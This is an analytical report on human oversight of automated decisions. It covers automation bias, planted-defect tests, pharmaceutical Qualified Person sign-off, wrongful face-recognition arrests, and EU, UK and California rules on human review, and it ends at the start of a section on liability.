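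The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the tests measured vigilance rather than automation bias. To test whether operators catch a detector's misses, a factory must plant defects that the screen doesn't flag, either defects collected for a paired test or others with the flag suppressed. Planting 100 defects in every 10,000 hoods would take about 50 minutes of inspection time, plus the work of making sure none of them ships.

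### Displayed uncertainty and limits on workload

A screen can also show how much to trust a result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

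This is a useful gain for doctors who already had AI training, but it may be smaller in practice. Three other models have a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher inserted. They are less likely to spot one that language models tend to share, and a green light on that error could make the doctor less careful. The method also requires running all three models on every case, and the trial can't show which part of the display helped.

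More information doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants saw both more detailed advice and explanations, but this was because they followed the AI more often. They didn't get better at spotting its errors, so the same display could have made results worse with a less accurate AI. *AI Consilium* also describes a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove this harm.

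There is less evidence for limiting workload. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one (about 7% of assessments), but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Slowing a line may therefore make errors less serious but not less frequent.

Airports limit the time people spend at the screen. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes, which requires training everyone on the team for every position. Slowing the line reduces output, so a deployer may find it harder to accept than a new display, even when operators have no time to use the display.

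### What makes a check real

Independent information matters most, because the other conditions can't help an operator who lacks it, such as the supervisor who has only a dashboard. The information must also be easy to consult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

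Operators also need time, but time may not be enough. Skitka's students had the correct readings in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions. If a deployer slows the line without giving operators a reason to look, they may just agree with the machine more slowly. The reason could be that a supervisor will ask them about a random sample of their decisions, or that they know some of the hoods are tests.

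An operator's skill determines what they can find by looking. The brain scan study suggests that knowing specifically what the machine wrongly flags as a defect is especially useful. For the hood cell, this would mean training operators on the backlit icons it wrongly flags and the faint cracks it misses.

Feedback keeps operators' inspection skills useful and shows whether their checks work. If, over a month of ordinary shifts, a factory plants 100 defects that the automated system doesn't flag and operators catch 40, the factory knows they catch roughly 30% to 50% of similar defects. If they catch only two, the factory should find out whether they lack time, a clear view of the glass, training, or a reason to look. It should not count their approval as a second inspection until the number improves.

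## Supervisors, sign-off and independent confirmation

After the operator has accepted the day's hoods, a supervisor usually has to sign for the batch. This sign-off links the decision to a named person, so an investigator knows whom to ask and the signer has a reason to check before signing. But that reason does little good unless the signer has the authority to refuse, enough time to look, some information that doesn't come from the result being checked, and protection from managers who want the goods shipped.

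### The Qualified Person in EU drug manufacturing

European medicines law has required a named signer since 1975. No batch of medicine may go on sale in the EU until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified that it was made and checked in line with the law, the product's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice (GMP), the official rules for making medicines. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, while the QP is responsible for each batch. The company is therefore responsible for a previously unknown side effect, but if one batch contains the wrong dose, the QP who certified it also has to explain why.

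The QP must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that any extra national requirements have been met, and that the certification is recorded in the register. Annex 16 lists 21 further points that the QP must ensure are met, but the QP may delegate these to trained staff or outside firms. A batch's ingredient may be made in one country, pressed into tablets in a second and packed in a third, so the QP has to rely on what other people report.

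| What the QP relies on | Who vouches for it | What the QP needs before certifying |
|---|---|---|
| Work done at another EU site | That site's own QP, in a signed confirmation | A written agreement on who is responsible for what, including who assesses deviations |
| Manufacturing and testing sites | Auditors, who may work for an outside firm | An approved audit report, and knowledge of any outcome critical to quality |
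| Test results | The quality control laboratory | Results that meet the authorised specification |
| Processes and equipment | The staff who validated them | Evidence that they still perform as validated |
| Investigations into anything unusual | The investigators | Findings complete enough to support a decision |

Annex 16 also calls for "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". If a camera system inspects the vials, a record that 10,000 passed gives the QP no more assurance than the hood supervisor's dashboard, unless the QP also knows how many known defects the system has caught recently.

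Australia has a similar role, the authorised person. *Release for Supply (Batch Certification)*, a presentation from the country's medicines regulator (Hantzinikolas, 2025), lists as a myth that an authorised person's job is done once they have collated the information. Another myth is that a manufacturer can't share its information with the signer. Hantzinikolas suggests a confidentiality agreement, or sending the information directly to the authorised person.

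### Whether the Qualified Person can refuse

The QP's authority to refuse is strong because a batch cannot go on sale without certification. Until it is certified, the batch must stay at the manufacturing site or in quarantine at another approved site. If the QP falls ill or runs out of time, the release is delayed. For remote certification, according to *EU-GMP*, an industry news page, only the QP may have editing access to the certification function, so a production manager can't certify a batch in the QP's place.

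The QP has less discretion to certify a batch than to refuse one. If something unexpected happened during manufacture, the QP may certify the batch only if it meets the registered specifications and a risk assessment concludes that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The same test applies even if there is a shortage or a customer is waiting.

The penalties fall on the QP personally. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) allows member states to suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. In the UK, which kept the role after leaving the EU, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025) warns that certifying a batch without adequate oversight may count as professional misconduct. The professional body and the regulator would treat certification without the required checks as misconduct even if it was unintentional.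 These penalties give the QP a strong reason to avoid a wrong "go", while the employer bears most of the cost of a wrong "stop". This imbalance seems right for medicines, since patients can't check the quality of what they take.

Protection from production pressure is weaker. The UK code expects QPs to tell senior management if there are too few of them, and to refuse product types they lack the knowledge to judge. A QP under undue pressure can get confidential advice from a professional body, but the company still pays the QP's salary. Hantzinikolas notes that an organisation chart must show where the authorised person stands relative to the heads of production and quality control. This makes a conflict of interest easier for an inspector to see, but doesn't remove it. A company could go further by letting only the head of quality set the QP's pay, and by requiring any manager who disputes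 a QP's refusal to put the objection in writing.

### Draft Annex 22: testing the model less and the operator more

In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, published draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output).

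The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs a human operator's decision. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records of the human review. The operator may have to check every output, depending on the risk and on how well the company tested the model.

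This is better than an instruction that a human must verify the results, because the company has to watch whether the human does. But it may reduce testing by less than it seems to. As explained earlier, a company can show with 95% confidence that a model catches at least 95% of defects by testing it on 59 without a miss. If the company tests only 14 without a miss, it can show only that the model catches at least 81%. To bring the combined rate back to 95%, the operator must catch about 74% of the defects the model misses. To show that, the company must test the operator on ten such defects without a miss. If the model misses 5% of defects, the company needs about 200 defective vials to collect those ten, far more than the 45 it avoided by testing the model on 14 instead of 59.

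Other parts of the draft help the person who signs. A subject expert must approve the intended use and the acceptance criteria before testing starts, so nobody can lower the pass mark after seeing the results. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process, so they would have to measure it first. When a model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided".

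Checking every output can still miss a serious fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from the approved process). The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never had a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the tool didn't find the words it associated with high risk.

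A supervisor is better placed than a reviewer to catch this kind of error. If 15% of deviations are normally high-risk, a site has a 44% chance of having no high ratings among its first five. The chance of having none among 40 is about 0.15%, even though no single rating would look wrong. A supervisor who signs for the process should therefore see its results grouped by site, product and shift, rather than reread individual items that a reviewer has already approved.

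### The dispute over generative models

The draft excludes generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses. Companies may use it for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the feedback favoured judging a model by its use and risks. He said the drafting group was considering whether it could change the text accordingly.

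The case for excluding language models is that a company can't easily produce the evidence the draft requires for other models. Drapeau, who doesn't think the ban matters much, describes three difficulties. A company can't prove that a language model has never seen its test cases if it doesn't know what the model was trained on. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean the sentence is true, so the model may fail to report "undecided" when it should. A supplier that hosts the model can also change it without the company noticing.

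The opposing argument is that drug companies already manage variable processes, including people, by measuring how they perform. Drapeau proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeating the test when any of these changes. The test would check, for example, whether the reviewer can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The proposal is sensible, but it requires many more tests and can't solve the problem of models that change without notice.

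EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* event page describes an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. EMA asked whether guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a model can do, could reliably contain invented data, and what human oversight they would still require. It also asked whether any critical decisions are such that no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry association representatives as leaders of the sessions on all six topics, including human oversight and accountability. They know the factories best, but their members also want permission to use the technology, so the drafting group has reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

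The draft was not yet final on 4 November 2026, and it still contained the exclusion. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text to go to the Commission by the end of the year. The law on QPs is also changing. Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*, a presentation to a forum for QPs, expects a new directive to replace the 2001 one and the new legislation to apply from 2028.

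Someone will have to sign, whatever the final text permits. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, argues that AI can't currently replace the Qualified Person's scientific judgement or legal accountability. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cited a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The unit's authority to stop those documents was of no use without a proper review.

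### A face recognition match as a lead

Many police forces have a similar formal rule for face recognition. The software compares an image of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns a ranked list of similar faces. Under the rule, a match is only a lead, and police must find other evidence before arresting anyone. Several wrongful arrests happened because police counted a second look at the same face as that evidence.

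Robert Williams's case is the best known. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned 243 candidates. An old driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the list, and the analyst judged it the best match. The report to Detroit police stated that the match was only a lead and did not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

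A detective then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor hadn't been there during the theft and had only watched the video. She picked Williams, a magistrate approved a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours.

The lineup was the sign-off that failed. The contractor compared a photograph of Williams with the video, as the software and the analyst had already done. On the warrant application, though, her choice looked like an eyewitness identification. The magistrate could have caught the problem by asking what the contractor had seen in person.

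### Detroit's confirmation rules

Even a real eyewitness provides less independent confirmation than usual when the suspect came from a face search. The software chooses people who look like the culprit, so an innocent suspect it finds will resemble the culprit, whereas one found through, say, a fingerprint or a stolen phone may look nothing like them.

As an invented example, suppose half the leads from a search are right and a witness picks the culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time. If witnesses pick an innocent suspect who doesn't resemble the culprit 5% of the time, the suspect they pick is guilty in 0.30/(0.30 + 0.025), or about 92%, of cases. If they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the figure is only 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. The witness may be equally confident in both situations.

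In its June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit paid $300,000 and accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on that result plus a lineup that followed from it. They may hold such a lineup only if independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

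The rule is most useful because it requires detectives to find other evidence before the lineup, so a misleading identification can't lead everyone to stop looking. Police will have to drop some correct leads when the only other evidence is a witness. They can lose fewer of these by checking phone records, receipts or physical descriptions, which are often quick to obtain and don't depend on the face.

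### Wrongful arrests in 2025 and 2026

Detroit's rules don't bind other forces, and similar arrests have continued elsewhere.

| Person arrested | What police treated as confirmation | Evidence that pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Trevis Williams, New York, April 2025 | The victim picked his photograph from a lineup | He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and phone data placed him about 12 miles away |
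| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, July 2025 | A detective compared her licence and social media photographs with images of a bank fraud suspect in Fargo, North Dakota | Bank records showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, January 2026 | Officers judged that he looked like the suspect in a burglary in Milton Keynes | The man in the footage looked noticeably younger |

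In New York, the sign-off that failed was again a lineup held after a face search. The victim had seen the perpetrator, which makes the identification better evidence than the one in Detroit in 2020, but the detective had a physical description that ruled out Trevis Williams. Police held Williams for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. Detroit's rules would not have allowed the lineup without other evidence.

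Lipps spent more than five months in jail. The detective's visual comparison was another opinion about her face, not a different kind of evidence. Her bank records settled the matter once someone checked them, and investigators could have requested them before seeking a warrant. British police likewise relied on their own judgement of the resemblance as confirmation when they arrested Choudhury, whom they held for almost ten hours.

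These cases show that a written warning on a match is a weak safeguard when officers can satisfy it by looking at the two faces again. The cases can't be used to estimate how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because police forces don't publish usable figures on searches and arrests.

### Why more approvers can mean less checking

Adding another approver does not always prevent a mistake. Under a policy Detroit adopted in 2019, a second examiner and a supervisor had to agree with a face recognition match before it went to a detective. In February 2023, Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the woman involved as pregnant. Three people agreeing on the resemblance could not catch this discrepancy, because none of them had the job of comparing Woodruff with the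 rest of the evidence.

Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. People do less when they believe that others will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with students who heard, over an intercom, what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Students responding to a stranger's emergency differ greatly from trained inspectors signing a form, so this result alone is weak evidence about approvals.

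Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were no better than individuals at avoiding automation errors. In 2023, Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them saw boards that a robot had apparently already checked. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. The inspectors working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups examined about the same area of the boards, so inspectors who relied on the robot may have looked at the defects without noticing them.

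The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a children's hospital in Australia, where Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them, but only 1% of those doses got an independent check. For more than 92%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose. The compulsory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional check, perhaps because they asked for help when they had doubts.

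The study was observational, so it can't prove that compulsory checks are useless. But it suggests that nurses can satisfy a rule that counts signatures without checking independently, since the second nurse's signature looks the same in the record whether they worked out the dose themselves or just agreed with the first nurse's answer.

### Separate reporting lines and separate evidence

The usual reply, which seems right, is that these are failures of badly designed checks, and that two approvers can be independent if they report to different managers and use different evidence. But these two remedies solve different problems. A separate reporting line protects an approver who wants to refuse, but it doesn't help one who sees the same wrong result as everyone else and so has no reason to refuse. Detroit's second examiner would have been looking at the same two photographs even in a different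 department.

Separate evidence is therefore more important, and approvers should also answer different questions. Under Annex 16, when QPs at several sites share responsibility for a batch, a written agreement specifies what each one confirms, and the final QP must make sure that nothing is missing. In a police force, an examiner could confirm the facial resemblance, and a detective could confirm evidence unrelated to the face. A supervisor could then refuse any arrest request that lacks the detective's confirmation. The EU's two-person rule for certain biometric matches will add little if both people see only the match.

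When two people, or a person and a machine, must answer the same question, they should judge separately. An officer who runs a lineup shouldn't know which photograph the software selected, and a second nurse should calculate the dose from the prescription. Separate judgments take more time, so an organisation is better off requiring them only for a few dangerous decisions. A hospital that requires 3,500 independent checks but completes only 36 would probably do better to require 300 and provide enough staff to do them.

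In the hood factory, the quality department should send the results of its planted-defect tests directly to the supervisor, without going through the production manager. These results give the supervisor independent evidence of whether the detector works, which a quick look at a few finished hoods can't provide. With 20 defects in 10,000 items, a random sample of ten per shift would contain a defect only about once in 50 shifts, even if the detector had stopped working altogether. If the line catches too few planted defects, the supervisor should be able to hold the batch until somebody has inspected the glass, without losing a bonus.

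## Regulatory duties of suppliers and users

A hood factory can choose whether to show its supervisor the results of planted-defect tests. In other fields, the law requires some safeguards of this kind. Regulators can enforce these requirements before anyone is hurt, whereas compensation rules apply only afterwards. The main European statute is the EU AI Act of 2024, which calls the supplier the "provider". Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Data protection law separately restricts automated decisions about people.

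### When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates, one for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and a later one for AI in regulated products.

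| System | Status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition that searches a database for a match | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software that reads scans, if an outside body must assess it | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component of a factory machine | Moved to machinery law in 2026 | 2 August 2028 at the latest, under separate Commission rules |
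| Detector that looks only for cosmetic flaws | Quality control unrelated to safety | Never |
| Military targeting software | Outside the Act | Never |

A detector meant to catch dangerous cracks is harder to classify than one that looks for scratches. The 2026 amendments exclude quality control unrelated to safety, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The hood cell probably isn't high-risk in either case, because it is part of the production line, not the hood.

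A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption spares suppliers from recertifying old products, but it also discourages them from fixing a known weakness if the fix would count as a significant change.

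Suppliers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amendments they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

### Oversight that the supplier designs

Under Article 14 of the amended EU AI Act, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely.

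The system must also enable operators to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is probably the weakest part of the article, since Skitka's students expected the aid to make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The word "effectively" could be more useful, because a supplier would struggle to defend its design if a trial showed that operators missed nearly all of the system's errors. But the Act doesn't specify what share they must catch.

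Deployers have to follow the supplier's instructions, so if the manual says that a human must verify every result, that can become the deployer's legal duty. Article 14 gives the deployer some protection, because any measure that the supplier leaves to it must be "appropriate" for the deployer to implement. A supplier that advertises a saving in inspection time but requires full inspection in the manual would have trouble meeting that condition.

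### When a deployer becomes the supplier

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. An employer that builds such an agent from a general-purpose chatbot becomes the supplier of a hiring system.

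A deployer's status is less clear when it moves the threshold. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the supplier didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A hospital that moves the threshold within the range the supplier assessed should therefore remain a deployer, while one that goes outside that range may not. As of June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until they are final, the supplier should state the permitted range in writing, with the expected misses and false alarms at each end.

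After a deployer becomes the supplier, the original supplier must still help it comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. But the original supplier does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That is fair to a chatbot company that never meant to enter the hiring business, but it means an employer that ignores the restriction has to find the failure modes itself.

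Article 25 also covers companies further up the supply chain. If a maker of scan-reading software builds it on another firm's neural network, the two firms must agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, whose providers have further duties.

### What the deployer owes its operators

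Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because the duty falls on the organisation, if something goes wrong and the operator had no time to look or no power to refuse, that is evidence against the deployer. The article doesn't mention time, but a person who has two seconds per case can hardly have the necessary support.

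Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Someone therefore needs the authority to make a no-go decision about the system as well as the items it checks.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. The minimum is too short for some uses. A cancer that radiologists and software miss at one breast screening may not be found until the next, often two years later, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have no record of what the software reported. The logs also may not show what the operators did, so a deployer that wants to prove they checked the system's results should record their decisions alongside those results.

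### The two-person rule and its exceptions

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means working out who someone is by comparing, for example, their face with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, so the same lookalike can fool both. It also doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

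EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities by treating the requirement as disproportionate. The justification is presumably that a single officer on a night shift may have to act quickly, but an exception limited to emergencies would have been enough for that. Because these authorities can detain or deport people, the broader exception could remove the second check where a wrong match does the most harm.

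Article 26 also requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led to Robert Williams in Detroit might well have qualified for this exception in Europe.

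European police also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of such a search. That wouldn't necessarily have protected Williams, because the detective also had a lineup identification, though it was worthless. Detroit's settlement is stricter because it doesn't accept such a lineup as confirmation. The Act lets member states pass stricter laws, and they would do well to copy Detroit's rule.

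### The credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22, quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still take such decisions, with safeguards, if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains that the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

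The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule, by having a person approve the result. Under the AI Act, however, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as quoted by Data Protection Report.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, closed part of this gap. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency would not disclose how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

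The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used it. According to that description, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know that logic. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* describes this as the gap in protection that the Court wanted to avoid. Under the judgment, the company that can explain the score must do so, and it needs a lawful basis for producing it. This moves part of the responsibility to the supplier of the score, although the bank remains responsible for how it uses the score.

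The judgment concerns the effect on the person refused, which an average can hide. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people with poor credit scores. It refuses 98 of those 100, but decides the other 900 on its own evidence and refuses half of them. Its overall ResQu score would be 0.92, which suggests that the bank makes most of the decision, even though the agency has in effect already made it for people with poor credit scores.

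A supplier can't avoid responsibility by telling its customers not to rely only on the score, because its responsibility depends on how they use it. This is also the main difficulty for suppliers, since the same score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another. A supplier should therefore require its customers to report how often they override a poor score. The judgment could apply in the same way to suppliers of hiring software, but not to the supplier of a hood detector, because the detector makes no decisions about people.

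### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change in British law, in force since 5 February 2026, from a general prohibition on automated decisions with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under Article 22A, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform the person affected and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

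The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the reviewer must

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
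- take the relevant data into account.

The reviewer must do this for every decision, so checking a random sample doesn't make the unchecked ones human decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before the system assesses anyone. But when software applies a rule the business has set, such as which payment cards to accept, the decision is still the business's own. Likewise, an employer that automatically rejects drivers without a licence has made that decision itself. If it automatically rejects everyone who scores below 0.7 for "suitability", however, the system has evaluated the person and the decision is automated.

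The ICO studied more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates applicants red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every application reads the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

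This is the right way to apply the test, because a process can have a real human check for some people and none for others. Nobody checks the rejected applicants, just as nobody looks at the unflagged glass that passes through the hood cell. The test is harder to apply when a manager agrees with every score because, as with the ResQu score, the decisions alone don't show whether anyone checked. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the time spent on each application.

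An employer that doesn't want to review every applicant can admit that its rejections are automated and provide the safeguards instead. At six minutes each, reviewing 1,000 applicants takes 100 hours. If 5% ask for human intervention, reviewing their cases takes five hours. This approach is at least honest, but it leaves errors uncorrected for applicants who don't ask.

Different rules apply to the intelligence services and the police. A decision by the intelligence services is not entirely automated if a person has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a person on the loop who never intervenes may be enough. Police can skip the usual safeguards to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

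### California's rule for health insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a human decision, even if safeguards are in place, when health insurers use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment. Insurers can apparently still use software to approve requests quickly.

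The law therefore requires a human to check for wrong denials, the error that the insurer has least reason to avoid. An insurer pays for treatment it wrongly approves, but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial. European lawmakers could use the same principle to decide which automated decisions most need human review.

But a doctor can sign off on a software recommendation without properly reviewing it, just as a hiring manager can. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Because the California law lists what the professional must consider, a regulator that asks for the records could treat such a short review time as strong evidence of a breach.

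### Mistaken assumptions about operators

The EDPS argues that regulators and deployers often expect too much of the people who oversee automated systems. Its 2025 paper contains no legal interpretation, but several of its examples can be compared with the rules.

| Mistaken assumption | Where it failed | What the rules do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators are free to overrule the system | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides | The AI Act requires deployers to give operators authority and support |
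| Operators are trying to find errors | Australian welfare staff processed automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume | The AI Act's oversight articles and the UK test don't mention targets or pay |
| Explanations help operators | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of treatment | The AI Act still relies on operators to interpret the output |
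| The system hands over cases it can't judge | A British symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks | Article 14 has no express duty to report "undecided" |
| Operators make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time and information to challenge IBM's cancer software | The AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management |

The rules deal best with human overseers' authority and worst with their motives. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such people more authority to overrule the system wouldn't make them use that authority to protect applicants.

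Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame onto operators. He would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use and show that the proposed oversight works. His objection is serious under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a powerless reviewer can take a decision outside that restriction and leave the person affected with fewer rights than if nobody had reviewed it.

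There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Article 26 would give a Polish adviser whose manager banned overrides a legal argument rather than only a complaint. People can also use facts the system never had, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps. Most of the EDPS's examples involve operators who lacked time, training or authority, which a deployer can provide. The EDPS wants to keep human oversight as one safeguard among several. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it proposes that deployers treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

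That presumption would improve the rules if deployers could rebut it only with evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is an override button, but not that anyone uses it well. A basic experiment need not be expensive. For example, an employer could add 20 strong invented applications to a real applicant pool, each with a deliberately low score. If the managers advance 15 of them despite the scores, the employer can be more than 95% confident that they would advance over half of similar applicants. If they advance only one or two, the employer should treat its rejections as automated and tell the applicants so.

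## Who is liable after a wrong decision

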